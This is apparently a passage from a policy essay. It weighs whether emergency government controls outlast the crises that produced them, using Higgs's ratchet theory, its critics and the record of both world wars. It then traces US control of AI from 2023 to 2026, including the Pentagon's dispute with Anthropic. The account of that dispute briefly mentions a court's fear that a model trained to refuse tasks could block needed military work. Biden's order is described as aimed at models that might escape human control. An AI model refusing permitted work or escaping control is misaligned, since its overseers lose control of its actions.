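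Higgs draws this on a logarithmic scale, where the slope of the line shows the rate of growth. Suppose a government of size 100 is growing by 3 percent a year, which would take it to about 134 in ten years. A crisis takes it to 200, and by the tenth year retrenchment has brought it down to 150, about 12 percent above the old trend. If growth then returns to 3 percent a year, the government stays about 12 percent larger than it would have been without the crisis. However, Higgs's index is meant to combine the government's size, scope and power, and there is no agreed way to calculate it.

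The ratchet also depends on what people believe government is for. Higgs thinks it has worked fully only since the early twentieth century, when Americans began to look to the government first in an emergency. In the depression of the 1890s, President Cleveland's administration refused to fund work relief or fix farm prices, yet it intervened forcefully in labour disturbances in Chicago, because the prevailing ideology made an exception for law and order. Similarly, an administration that dislikes regulating business may still accept strong control of AI in the name of security.

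### Why retrenchment stops short

Emergency programmes create clients with an interest in keeping them going. Higgs uses the term "iron triangle" for a congressional committee that funds a programme, the agency that runs it and the businesses that profit from it. All of them lose heavily if the programme closes, while each taxpayer saves very little. People also fight harder to keep a benefit than to gain it. In the Second World War the US military had more than 18,000 prime contractors, but according to a passage that Lanke quotes from the book, 100 firms received two-thirds of the business. The military wanted reliable goods quickly and large firms could supply them; Higgs found no conspiracy. An AI emergency programme would have few clients from the start, because few companies can train a frontier model.

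An agency can outlive its original task by finding another. During the First World War, the War Finance Corporation steered capital to war industries. After the armistice, its managing director and others saw an opportunity in financing American exports to Europe.

Law makes emergency control harder still to undo. Higgs ranks what a crisis can leave behind by how well it serves the people who wanted it. From least to most useful, the list runs from new officials to new policies, new agencies, new statutes and new court decisions. Repealing a law is harder than passing one, because a minority in the Senate can obstruct repeal and the public rarely takes an interest. A court that defers to the government in wartime also sets a precedent that lawyers can cite in peacetime. The Supreme Court's First World War rulings on rent control and conscription still carry weight as precedents.

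One of Higgs's own examples complicates the ranking. The Supreme Court struck down the Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933 three years after Congress passed it, but farm support continued under new statutes, so the policy outlived the law. Higgs also cites the historian Broadus Mitchell, who found that the act's framers called it an emergency measure to win over Congress but had always intended a long-term policy. Congress passed the act because of the Depression, but the programme did not depend on the Depression continuing, so the crisis explains only the timing of the measure and there were other reasons for keeping it.

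Higgs gives most weight to changes in belief. People who have lived through a crisis tend to credit whatever the government did, whether or not it helped, and they trust the government with more next time. The officials in charge encourage this by writing memoirs about their success.

Some of those officials also carry wartime habits into later posts. In the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, Higgs quotes Godfrey Hodgson's biography of Henry Stimson, the US secretary of war from 1940 to 1945. Hodgson wrote that war service gave a generation of educated Americans "a taste for power, as opposed to business success". They took their contacts and attitudes back to law offices and classrooms, and several of Stimson's associates, including John McCloy and Robert Lovett, helped run Cold War policy. This effect does not appear in budgets, and it is hard to test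 because ambitious people with similar views might have risen without a war.

Crises can also build on one another. Hall (2025) describes an extension of Higgs's model, developed with Christopher Coyne, to "compounded" crises, in which several real or perceived emergencies add to the growth of government. If a new crisis arrives before the government has finished scaling back after the last one, the next expansion starts from a higher level. Overlapping crises also make persistence harder to identify, because control that looks left over from the first danger may be a response to the second.

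### Taxes and the garrison state

The economists Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman described a related pattern in *The Growth of Public Expenditure in the United Kingdom* (1961). British public spending rose from roughly a tenth of national output in 1890 to more than a third in 1955, with much of the increase coming in steps around the two world wars. In peacetime, they argued, the taxes people consider tolerable limit what a government can spend. In their account, people accept much higher taxes during a war and are used to them by the time it ends, and civilian spending then replaces some of the military spending. They called this the displacement effect. They also described an "inspection effect", in which war forces governments and voters to notice social problems they had neglected.

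The displacement effect concerns money, so it gives only limited support to the view that emergency control lasts. A country can keep its wartime tax rates and spend the revenue on pensions after it has abolished rationing and censorship. Likewise, a larger research budget might outlast an AI emergency even if officials no longer control what companies release.

In "The Garrison State" (1941), the political scientist Harold Lasswell worried that the world might be moving towards states in which "specialists on violence", mainly soldiers, replaced businessmen as the most powerful group. He argued that air power had exposed whole populations to attack, so preparing for war would involve the whole society. The specialists would have to learn civilian management and propaganda to rule. Lasswell called this a "developmental construct", a picture of where present trends might lead, and did not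 claim that it was inevitable.

Most of Lasswell's argument concerns a danger that continues. If the threat and the control both last for decades, the control has not outlasted its cause. His theory supports the claim that control outlasts the threat only through a further step, which is that rulers whose position depends on danger have reason to keep people frightened when the danger fades.

### Public demand for strong leaders

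Higgs's expansion phase starts with the public, and there is good evidence that threats increase support for leaders. In 1970 the political scientist John Mueller analysed 24 years of Gallup polls on presidents from Truman to Johnson and identified a "rally round the flag" effect, in which approval rises after a sudden, dramatic international event that directly involves the president. In the best-known later case, George W. Bush's approval in Gallup's polls rose from 51 percent just before September 11, 2001 to 90 percent about two weeks later. Mueller measured the effect by the time since the last such event, so his model assumes that it fades, as Bush's extra support did. A rally can help a president obtain a power, but something else has to keep that power in place after the rally ends.

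The political scientists Lasse Laustsen and Michael Bang Petersen study whether conflict makes people want a dominant leader, meaning one who leads by force and intimidation. Aarhus University's *When people prepare for conflict, dominant leaders take the stage* reports that in their work in Ukraine, people who had felt anger and hatred chose a dominant leader if they lived in the area of conflict in Crimea but not if they lived elsewhere.

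The largest recent test is *Cross-cultural evidence that intergroup conflict heightens preferences for dominant leaders* (Laustsen, Sheng and colleagues, 2025). The researchers surveyed 5,008 people in 25 countries in 2019 and 2020, randomly assigning them to imagine a war, peace, or only the election of a new leader. Each person then saw ten pairs of faces and chose who should lead the country. Each pair showed the same person's face, altered to look more dominant in one version and less dominant in the other. The probability of choosing the more dominant face was 54 percent in the war group, 46 percent in the group with no scenario and 42 percent in the peace group. The difference between war and peace was statistically significant in 19 countries, while Nigeria and Russia showed no trend. Most of the samples were students or other easily reached volunteers, and the researchers did not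 register their analysis in advance.

Laustsen, Mazepus and colleagues (2025), in *What traits do citizens value in leaders during war?*, tested whether people want more dominant leaders during a real war. They interviewed 1,081 Ukrainians aged 18 to 55 in towns and cities about two weeks after Russia's 2022 invasion, and 811 of them again in April. In the first round, half described the leader they wanted at that moment and half the leader they would want if peace returned. On a scale from 0 to 1, the wish for dominance was 0.033 higher among those thinking about the war, or about a fifth of a point on the original seven-point scale. Those who had first imagined peace raised their rating by 0.048 when asked in April about the actual situation. Even in wartime, people rated competence (0.89) and warmth (0.70) well above dominance (0.53).

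These experiments suggest that conflict modestly changes what people want from a leader, but they provide no evidence that the change lasts. One measured reactions to a scenario that people had just read, and the other covered less than two months of a war that has not ended. Laustsen and colleagues say that people in a long war might or might not get used to it and return to their earlier preferences. In the 25-country experiment, imagining peace lowered the preference for dominant leaders below its usual level, so people may want such leaders less when danger recedes.

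Wanting a dominant leader is also not the same as consenting to more legal power. PRIO's *War and the Preference for a Strong Leader* argues that Ukraine need not become more authoritarian, even if war increases the appeal of dominant leaders. Uncertain people may sometimes want more leadership in general, rather than dominance in particular. *When do people prefer dominant over prestigious political leaders?* found that some measures of economic uncertainty predicted a preference for both dominant leaders and prestigious ones, who win followers through expertise and generosity.

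### Who decides that the danger is over

In a 2021 article for BBC Future, Luke Kemp, who studies the collapse of societies, used the term "stomp reflex" for governments' tendency to respond to threats by taking emergency powers and tightening control. If he is right, control can grow in a crisis even where the public has not asked for it. A further argument is needed to explain why leaders are slow to give up those powers.

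The strongest argument is that the organisation that holds an emergency power is often the one that assesses the threat, using secret evidence. It loses staff, money and authority if it reports that the danger has passed, and few outsiders can check a report that the danger continues. This can bias its assessments even if officials do not lie. An official who gives up a power just before an attack may lose his career, but he will probably suffer nothing for keeping a useless power for ten years.

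Even an honest assessor would have trouble, because effective control hides the evidence that it is no longer needed. Suppose officials think there is a 50 percent chance that a hostile group is still active. An active group would have a 40 percent chance of carrying out an attack in any year without controls and a 5 percent chance with them. A year then passes without an attack, and the officials revise their estimate of the chance that the group is still active:

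- without controls: (0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5) = 38 percent
- with controls: (0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5) = 49 percent

Officials can learn a good deal about a threat from a quiet year without controls, but almost nothing from one in which the controls worked. They would then need other evidence, such as intelligence on the group behind the threat, which is the evidence most likely to be secret. Officials running Aschenbrenner's proposed AI project would face the same difficulty.

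Higgs's main example is the end of the Second World War. Military spending had risen from about 1 percent of US output in 1940 to a peak of more than 40 percent, and a return to the old level would have forced hundreds of generals and admirals to retire. Higgs is not surprised that the armed forces immediately saw a need for a large force to face the Soviet Union. But a motive to see a threat does not show that the threat was imaginary. Higgs accepts that the Soviet Union endangered many Europeans and Asians, and mainly disputes the danger to the United States. Anyone who thinks the Soviet threat was serious will see the large peacetime force as a response to a new danger rather than a leftover from the war.

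Someone outside the agency could assess the threat instead, but without access to the secret evidence, they might judge it less accurately than the agency would, despite the agency's self-interest.

### Permanent powers and slow decline

Supporters of the persistence view often list these mechanisms together, but some would preserve control indefinitely unless someone acted to end it, while others would fade even without reform.

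| Mechanism | Prediction once the danger has ended | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Statutes and court precedents | The power remains available indefinitely, even if nobody uses it | Legislators and courts soon remove it |
| Threat assessment by the holder of the power | Control continues for as long as the holder can find a danger | Agencies lower their own estimates and hand powers back |
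| Tolerance of higher taxes | Revenue stays above its old trend, perhaps for other purposes | Spending rises equally in similar countries that had no crisis |
| Clients of emergency programmes | Programmes shrink slowly or change their purpose | Agencies close on time despite organised beneficiaries |
| Officials' wartime habits | Influence fades as a generation retires, unless it trains successors | Officials who never served in the crisis behave in the same way |
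| Rally effects and demand for dominant leaders | Support falls within months or a few years | Support stays high long after peace returns |

A study that stops too early cannot distinguish permanent control from control that is slowly declining. In the earlier example, the government was 12 percent above its old trend after retrenchment. If it then grew by 2 percent a year while the old trend rose by 3 percent, the gap would close after about 11 years. Five years after retrenchment, the government would still be about 6 percent above the old trend, and an observer might mistake a slow return for a ratchet.

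It is also hard to tell whether emergency powers will last while the emergency is still going on. The legal scholar Chrystie Swiney reviewed the COVID-19 orders of nearly 60 democratic governments in *Will governments use pandemic emergency orders to expand their powers indefinitely?* (Good Authority, 2020). More than 90 percent of the countries had set an end date, and virtually all of those had already extended their orders by June 2020. The pandemic was only a few months old, so the extensions could have been sensible caution or the start of a ratchet effect. Swiney thought end dates and independent watchdogs could counteract that effect.

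Higgs complains that economists have tested his theory on government spending alone and dismissed it when they found no lasting rise. He is right that spending figures don't measure legal powers or attitudes. But his defence makes the theory hard to refute. If spending falls back, a supporter can point to a statute that remains. If Congress repeals the statute, the supporter can point to the attitudes of former officials. The theory also becomes difficult to test if its supporters can explain any case in which emergency control did not last by saying that the public held the wrong ideology.

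A supporter could avoid this by naming a measure and a date in advance. For AI, they might predict that ten years after independent observers agree the rivalry with China has ended, the Commerce Department will still be able to cut off foreign nationals' access to an American model without a vote in Congress. The prediction would fail if the department had lost that power by then and no other agency had gained it, however much the government was spending on AI.

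## The case that emergency control recedes with the danger

A mechanical ratchet has a catch that lets a wheel turn one way and stops it from turning back. In *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003), the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that politics has no such catch. They say that anyone who believes government power works like a ratchet has to explain what lets it rise in a crisis and then keeps it from falling, and they think nobody has done so.

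Posner and Vermeule defend American judges' usual practice of deferring to the president in wartime. They reject civil libertarians' objections that each emergency leaves the president permanently stronger and that frightened people support bad policies. Because they are defending a practice of the courts, their argument is mainly about legal powers and rights, and only indirectly about budgets or agencies.

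### The missing catch

Higgs argues that emergency controls outlast a crisis because fear overcomes inertia at the start and nothing as strong overcomes it afterwards. Inertia alone wouldn't explain this, because it makes laws hard to pass as well as hard to repeal. His argument explains the persistence of statutes better than that of executive orders. A new president can cancel an executive order in a day, as Trump did with the order behind Biden's AI reporting rule, but he needs Congress to repeal a statute.

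Posner and Vermeule also think the ratchet theory relies on implausible assumptions about the people who consent to emergency measures. If legislators know from experience that presidents never return a power, they have good reason to refuse it or attach an end date. Defenders of the theory have to explain why legislators would make the same mistake in every crisis. One possible explanation is that the measures burden other people. The Commerce Department's order of June 2026, for example, restricted foreign nationals, who cannot vote in American elections.

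Some apparent ratchets may be long-term trends that would have happened without the emergencies. Posner and Vermeule attribute the rise of presidential power more to changes in technology and population than to repeated emergencies. They add that people who fear the ratchet overlook trends in the opposite direction, such as the growth of individual rights.

Abraham Lincoln made a simpler argument when he defended military arrests during the Civil War. The Washington Examiner's *Executive Action* quotes him comparing them to emetics, medicines that make a patient vomit. Nobody, he argued, comes to like emetics so much during an illness that he keeps taking them once he is well. The comparison is fair for citizens who put up with a restriction, but less so for the officials who impose it and may enjoy the power.

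### Fear and underreaction

Posner and Vermeule also dispute the claim that panic produces bad policy. They think fear is just as likely to make people attend to dangers they had been ignoring, so a calm public may do too little. The attacks of September 11, 2001 showed that airline security had rested on the false assumptions that hijackers did not want to die and could not fly a plane. In *Emergencies and Political Change* (Posner and Vermeule, 2004), they accept that much of the support for tighter security afterwards may have come from people simply recalculating its costs and benefits.

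That article replies to Mark Tushnet, a law professor who argued, much as Higgs does, that emergencies let officials enact policies they already wanted. Posner and Vermeule agree that this happens. They list lasting results of American emergencies, including the end of slavery, Social Security and the modern administrative state, and regard most of them as progress. They think some changes last because people still want them after the danger has passed, and that no mechanism forces people to keep the rest.

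The difference is hard to observe. Congress has had many calm years in which to abolish Social Security and has not done so, which fits both continuing public support and Higgs's account, in which the people who benefit from a programme fight to keep it. They are also partly wrong to credit the First World War with creating the income tax, because Congress introduced the modern tax in 1913. The war raised the top rate from 15 percent in 1916 to 77 percent in 1918, and by 1925 Congress had cut it to 25 percent.

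Vermeule (2008) separates two questions that writers on emergencies often merge. Executives usually gain authority in an emergency, he writes, and the first question is whether they gain more than rational legislators would give them. The second is whether the power lasts too long, which can happen even if they gain exactly the right amount at the time.

*Terror in the Balance* (Posner and Vermeule, 2007) argues that judges should not second-guess security policy in an emergency. In a critical review, *Terror Conflated?*, the legal scholar Fionnuala Ní Aoláin says that Posner and Vermeule believe the constitutional structure rebounds once an emergency wanes, and that they base this view on only six periods of American history. She replies that emergency powers are rarely short-lived in any country, and that officials carry what they learn from exceptional law into ordinary law. She wants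 courts to examine executive action more strictly as time passes after the original crisis. Her short review mostly points to other research on how long such powers last, but it does identify a real gap in the book's argument, since a judge who defers because the president must act fast has much less reason to defer five years later.

### States that lose their enemy

The political scientist Michael Desch offers a reason for control to fall, which Posner and Vermeule's criticism lacks. In *War and strong states, peace and weak states?*, Desch (1996) argues that the world wars and the Cold War increased states' scope (the range of things they do) and cohesion (how well they hold together). A common enemy gives citizens a reason to accept taxes and orders and to set their quarrels aside, and they lose that reason if the enemy disappears.

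Desch thought the end of the Cold War might begin a "threat trough", a long period with much less international competition. He expected some states to break up and many to stop growing or shrink slightly. The Soviet Union and Yugoslavia had already broken up when he wrote, so they illustrate his theory without testing it. Later events in the United States fit his theory better. Defense spending fell from about 5 percent of national output in 1990 to about 3 percent in 2000, and active-duty personnel fell from 2 million to 1.4 million.

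However, the Defense Production Act and the Cold War intelligence agencies outlived the Soviet Union. Higgs also expects some retrenchment after a crisis, so a modest fall in defense spending fits both theories. Spending would have had to stay low for longer to distinguish between them, but it rose again after September 2001.

### Why Cold War mobilisation stayed partial

Aaron Friedberg's *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000) explains why four decades of rivalry with the Soviet Union did not turn the United States into the garrison state that Lasswell feared. Friedberg, a political scientist, credits institutions that divide power and a widespread American suspicion of strong central government, which he calls anti-statism. Together they limited how much power officials could take, even when the danger was greatest.

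President Truman asked Congress to require military training for all young men, but Congress never agreed. Resistance to high taxes encouraged President Eisenhower to rely on nuclear weapons, which were cheaper than a very large army. Officials planned to steer industry and move factories away from likely targets, but achieved little. The government bought more weapons from private companies and made fewer in its own arsenals. Friedberg thinks these limits on government helped the United States outlast the Soviet Union, because they left its economy healthier.

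If he is right, the government may have little control to give up after the danger passes, because it never took much. His account suggests that soft nationalization is a more likely future for AI than state command. But a company that sells only to the Pentagon, under the Pentagon's rules, is private mainly in its ownership. The argument also depends on features of American politics, so it gives little reason to expect the same restraint in China.

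### Ratchets in federal spending

In *Are There Ratchets in the Growth of Federal Government Spending?*, the economist Holcombe (1993) tested for ratchets in US federal spending, using figures going back to 1800. The unadjusted figures appear to show four, at the Civil War, the First World War, the Great Depression and the Second World War. Holcombe then adjusted for war-related spending and serial correlation.

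War-related spending matters because a government still paying veterans' pensions after a war spends more without controlling more. Serial correlation means that each year's spending resembles the previous year's, so even a temporary rise takes time to disappear. If 80 percent of any rise carries over into the next year, a rise of 100 still adds 33 after five years and 11 after ten.

After these adjustments Holcombe could clearly identify only the First World War and Great Depression ratchets. Both were closely associated with a lasting increase in the rate at which spending grew, and this creates a problem for the theory. In Higgs's diagram, growth returns to its old rate after a crisis. Suppose spending of 100 was growing by 3 percent a year:

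| | Spending after 20 years |
|---|---|
| No crisis | 181 |
| One lasting jump of 12 percent, then the old growth rate | 202 |
| No jump, but growth of 5 percent a year | 265 |

Holcombe (1997) concludes in *Federal Government Growth Before the New Deal* that the real puzzle is why government grew so much faster in the twentieth century than in the nineteenth. He dates the change to the Progressive Era, a period of reform before the First World War, and doubts that the federal government would be much smaller today if Franklin Roosevelt had never been president. The depression of the 1890s also suggests that a crisis is not enough to make government grow quickly. It was nearly as severe as the depression of the 1930s, but federal spending per person rose by only 3.3 percent a year in the 1890s, compared with 12.1 percent in the 1930s.

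Higgs has two good replies. First, the faster growth began close to two great crises, which may have caused it by changing what people expected of government. Second, adjusting for war spending could hide part of a ratchet, since a large army that remains after a war still counts as war-related spending. Holcombe also acknowledges that the nineteenth-century government looks less static if one counts regulation as well as spending.

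Other evidence is mixed. Econlib's *Government Spending* measures spending as a share of national output and concludes that a ratchet cannot explain the share's long stability before 1929 or its steady growth after 1953. On that measure, even the First World War had little lasting effect, because the share stays flat when spending and the economy grow together. By contrast, *Never Letting a Crisis Go to Waste and the Ratcheting Effect* reports that regulatory restrictions in US states grew by 0.41 percent between 2019 and 2020 and by 0.72 percent between 2020 and 2021. The increase was small and came mostly from states that lean Democratic, and the figures stop before the COVID-19 pandemic ended.

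### Demobilisation after the two world wars

The United States dismantled most of its war machine quickly after 1918 and again after 1945. The figures below are rounded. The spending shares are for federal fiscal years, so the peak for the Second World War is slightly lower than the one Higgs uses.

| | Before | Peak | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed forces, First World War | 180,000 (1916) | more than 4 million (1918) | 250,000 (1923) |
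| Defense share of output, First World War | under 1% (1916) | about 14% (1919) | about 1% (1923) |
| Armed forces, Second World War | 460,000 (1940) | 12 million (1945) | 1.4 million (1948) |
| Defense share of output, Second World War | 1.7% (1940) | about 37% (1945) | 3.5% (1948) |

The US government's use of its emergency powers fell the most after both world wars. The War Industries Board, which decided who received steel and other scarce materials, closed within two months of the armistice of November 1918. The Food and Fuel Administrations had closed by the end of 1920. The government took over the railways in December 1917 and returned them to their owners in March 1920. After the Second World War, the Office of Censorship and the War Production Board closed in November 1945, three months after Japan's surrender.

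Price controls lasted a year longer and ended because voters disliked them. In 1946 farmers kept cattle off the market while they waited for higher prices, and shoppers could not find meat. Truman lifted the controls on meat in October. His party lost both houses of Congress in November, and within days he ended most of the remaining controls. Wartime controls had beneficiaries, as Higgs says, but millions of people who felt their effects every week opposed them.

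The size of the government fell back less completely. By 1948 the armed forces had shrunk 88 percent from their peak but were still three times as large as in 1940, though the first confrontations with the Soviet Union had already begun. In 1923 they were about 40 percent larger than in 1916, though Congress had voted to enlarge the army before the country entered the First World War. Total federal spending was $0.7 billion in 1916, $18.5 billion in 1919 and $2.9 billion in 1927. Adjusted for inflation, spending in 1927 was about two and a half times what it was in 1916. More than a quarter of the 1927 total was interest, much of it on war debt.

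The record on legal powers is mixed. In 1920 Congress repealed the Sedition Act of 1918, which had made it a crime to abuse the government in print, but it left the Espionage Act of 1917 in force. The draft lapsed in 1947, and Congress restored it the following year because of the Soviet Union. The government's power to make companies fill military orders first also expired after the Second World War, and Congress restored it in 1950 through the Defense Production Act. Both powers had lapsed before a new rivalry led Congress to bring them back.

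### Wartime boards and the New Deal

The precedents and habits of wartime control receded least. During the Depression, officials rebuilt several agencies that their predecessors had closed. The Reconstruction Finance Corporation, which President Hoover set up in 1932 to lend to banks and railways, was modelled on the War Finance Corporation, and Eugene Meyer, who had run the wartime body, became the new one's first chairman. In 1933 Roosevelt's National Recovery Administration brought businesses together to agree on prices and wages, much as the War Industries Board had done. The new agency's head, Hugh Johnson, had been the army's representative on that board.

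Roosevelt encouraged the comparison with war. In his first inaugural address he said that, if Congress failed to act, he would ask for powers as great as he would have in a foreign invasion. Two days later he closed the country's banks under the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, which Congress had deliberately kept when it ended most wartime laws in 1921. The historian William Leuchtenburg's essay "The New Deal and the Analogue of War" (1964) describes many such borrowings from wartime.

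By 1925 officials were no longer running a wartime economy, as a count of agencies would have shown. But people who had run it were still alive, some of its laws remained, and a later government could copy its methods quickly. The war did not cause the Depression, and Roosevelt would probably have intervened in the economy without a wartime model, but the model influenced how he did it. That form of intervention was not permanent either, since the Supreme Court struck down the law behind the National Recovery Administration in 1935.

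### Four points of disagreement

Supporters of the two views disagree on four points:

1. **Whether rivalry concentrates control of AI at all.** Aschenbrenner expects competition with China to bring AI under a single chain of command. Friedberg's history suggests that American companies will keep many of their decisions even under a severe threat, and the supporters of deregulation think rivalry should give companies more freedom.
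2. **Whether earlier emergency control ended.** Posner and Vermeule can point to closed boards and soldiers who went home. Higgs can point to surviving statutes and to the New Deal agencies. Part of this dispute is about which measure of persistence matters most.
3. **Whether AI changes the answer.** Wartime controls ended partly because they were expensive and unpopular, and because the government needed millions of people to carry them out. Controls on AI might cost most voters nothing they notice, and AI could reduce the number of people a government needs.
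4. **Whether rules can force an end.** Supporters of sunset clauses and independent watchdogs believe that lawmakers can arrange the end of a power when they grant it. Posner and Vermeule found little evidence that constitutions or other laws restrain frightened people, who can ignore or rewrite the rules meant to bind them.

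## How rivalry has changed US control of AI since 2023

Between 2023 and 2026, the US government made AI companies report on their most powerful models, dropped that requirement in the name of American leadership, and then began intervening in individual companies' products on security grounds. Presidents and departments took every step in the table under existing law or by agreement with companies, so none needed a vote in Congress.

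| Date | Measure | Form of control | Danger officials cited | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | President Biden's reporting order | Compelled reporting | Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | Public text, and public comment on a draft rule |
| January 2025 | President Trump's repeal | Ends compelled reporting | Losing the American lead | Public text |
| March 2026 | Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic | Procurement terms | A supplier that might interfere with its own product | Two federal courts |
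| June 2, 2026 | Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary agreement | Cyberattacks that use AI | Public text, but secret tests |
| June 12, 2026 | Order on two Anthropic models | Export control | Hostile users who get past safeguards | No known court ruling before it ended |
| September 2026 | White House accord with AI companies | Voluntary agreement | Harm from advanced AI | No legal enforcement |

### Compelled reporting and its repeal

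Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Under the Defense Production Act, it required companies to report training any model with more than 10^26 computing operations, more than any known model had used at the time. Companies did not need permission to release these models. The order was aimed at models that might help non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, carry out powerful cyberattacks or escape human control. It dealt with foreign rivals mainly through a separate clause that would have required cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their computers.

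Most of the order gave instructions to federal agencies on subjects such as privacy, discrimination and jobs, according to the summary in *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring companies to report every quarter and asked for public comments. It had not finished the rule when Trump cancelled the order on January 20, 2025.

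Trump cited American leadership in AI as a reason to have fewer rules. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, list two of his 2025 orders among several actions meant to speed up the use of AI and reduce regulation. The first, in January, aimed to remove barriers to American leadership. In May the Commerce Department announced it was scrapping a Biden rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The second order, in December, told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. All three steps stood to give companies more freedom. But the December order also concentrated power, because it aimed to replace the decisions of fifty state legislatures with one federal policy.

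### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

At the start of 2026 Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and had been the first company to put frontier models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's family of models, for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to let the military use it for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In February Pentagon officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms.

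On February 27, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. In March, Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk" under two statutes. The Defense Department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defense work.

The two threats rested on nearly opposite claims. An order under the Defense Production Act would have treated Claude as something the military badly needed, while the designations treated it as too risky to use. Officials could believe without contradiction that the model was valuable and the company's restrictions were dangerous. But the designations also let them avoid the unsettled question of how far the act's powers extend.

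Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can create the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| What that person might do | Sabotage or subvert a system | Sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
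| First ruling | Blocked the designation on March 26 | Refused on April 8 to suspend the designation |
| Ruling on the merits | Unlawful, August 27 | Lawful by two votes to one, September 25 |
| Position in late November 2026 | Permanent injunction | In force, with a request for the full court to rehear the case |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled that a company openly enforcing its contract terms was not the kind of adversary Section 3252 describes. She also found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. "The empty invocation of national security is not a blank check," she wrote, as quoted in Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*. She doubted that officials feared sabotage, because they had kept trying to work with the company.

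Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, held that FASCSA covers anyone who might manipulate a product, whatever their motive. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, so in his view the department could reasonably fear that the company would block one the military needed. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions". The judges also saw no causal link between Anthropic's public criticism and its exclusion, which they attributed to the failed contract talks. The courts could both be right about the statutes, which are worded differently, but they disagree about why the Pentagon acted.

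The department's behaviour somewhat supports Lin. It used Claude in the Iran war even after the talks failed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But an army that has built a product into its systems may need months to replace it, even if it sincerely distrusts the supplier.

Katsas's reading of the law could affect many other companies. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a cloud provider would become a supply chain risk by warning that it will cut off a non-paying customer. On October 13, Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing, complaining of "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the petition on November 18, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant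 legal question (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Full courts rarely grant such requests, but Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), expected this one to succeed because the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

China hardly figures in the government's dispute with Anthropic. The government said it feared that a supplier would limit what the military could do, and the war with Iran, which began within days of the break with Anthropic, made the matter urgent. The D.C. Circuit cited the war when it excused the department for giving the company so little chance to respond, which is the kind of wartime deference that Posner and Vermeule defend. The court ruled more than six months after the designation, but it considered whether the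 need had been urgent in March.

### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. The White House prepared an order on such models, invited leading AI executives to see Trump sign it in late May, and then abruptly postponed it, according to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Trump signed a nearly identical version, Executive Order 14409, on June 2. The opening of White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the official text, credits American leadership partly to the government's refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The rest of the order gives the government an early look at new models, in four steps:

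1. Federal agencies develop a classified benchmark, which is a secret set of tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and choose a threshold.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic espionage and protects military networks, consults other officials and decides whether a model is above the threshold. If it is, he designates it a "covered frontier model".
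3. The developer may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to anyone else.
4. The developer then releases it to "trusted partners", chosen in collaboration with the government, before any wider release.

The May draft had allowed the government up to 90 days, while some people in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The 30-day period covers only the time before release to trusted partners, so the public might wait longer.

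The order expressly bars officials from treating it as authority to require licenses or clearance before release. Just Security, a legal website, argues that Trump could not lawfully have imposed either requirement, because the order relies on no statute that would allow it. Frazier and Dean Ball, the critic of an AI Manhattan Project, had proposed a similar "kick the tires" period. Frazier described the order's testing provision as "conspicuously hands-off".

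Companies still had reasons to take part. Levi and colleagues warned that those that stayed out might find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners. Oversight was also weaker than in 2023. Biden's threshold of 10^26 operations was public, so anyone could work out whether a model exceeded it. Under the 2026 order, an intelligence official applies a threshold that depends on secret tests, so outsiders cannot check whether the official treats companies alike.

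### Eighteen days without Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, ten days after Trump had disclaimed mandatory licensing, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter telling it to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Both products use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had extra safeguards and was on general sale, while Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards and went only to selected users. The law firm Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used export controls on a particular frontier model.

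The department did not order a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out. Anthropic said it cut off Americans too to be sure it complied. Whether officials expected that is unclear.

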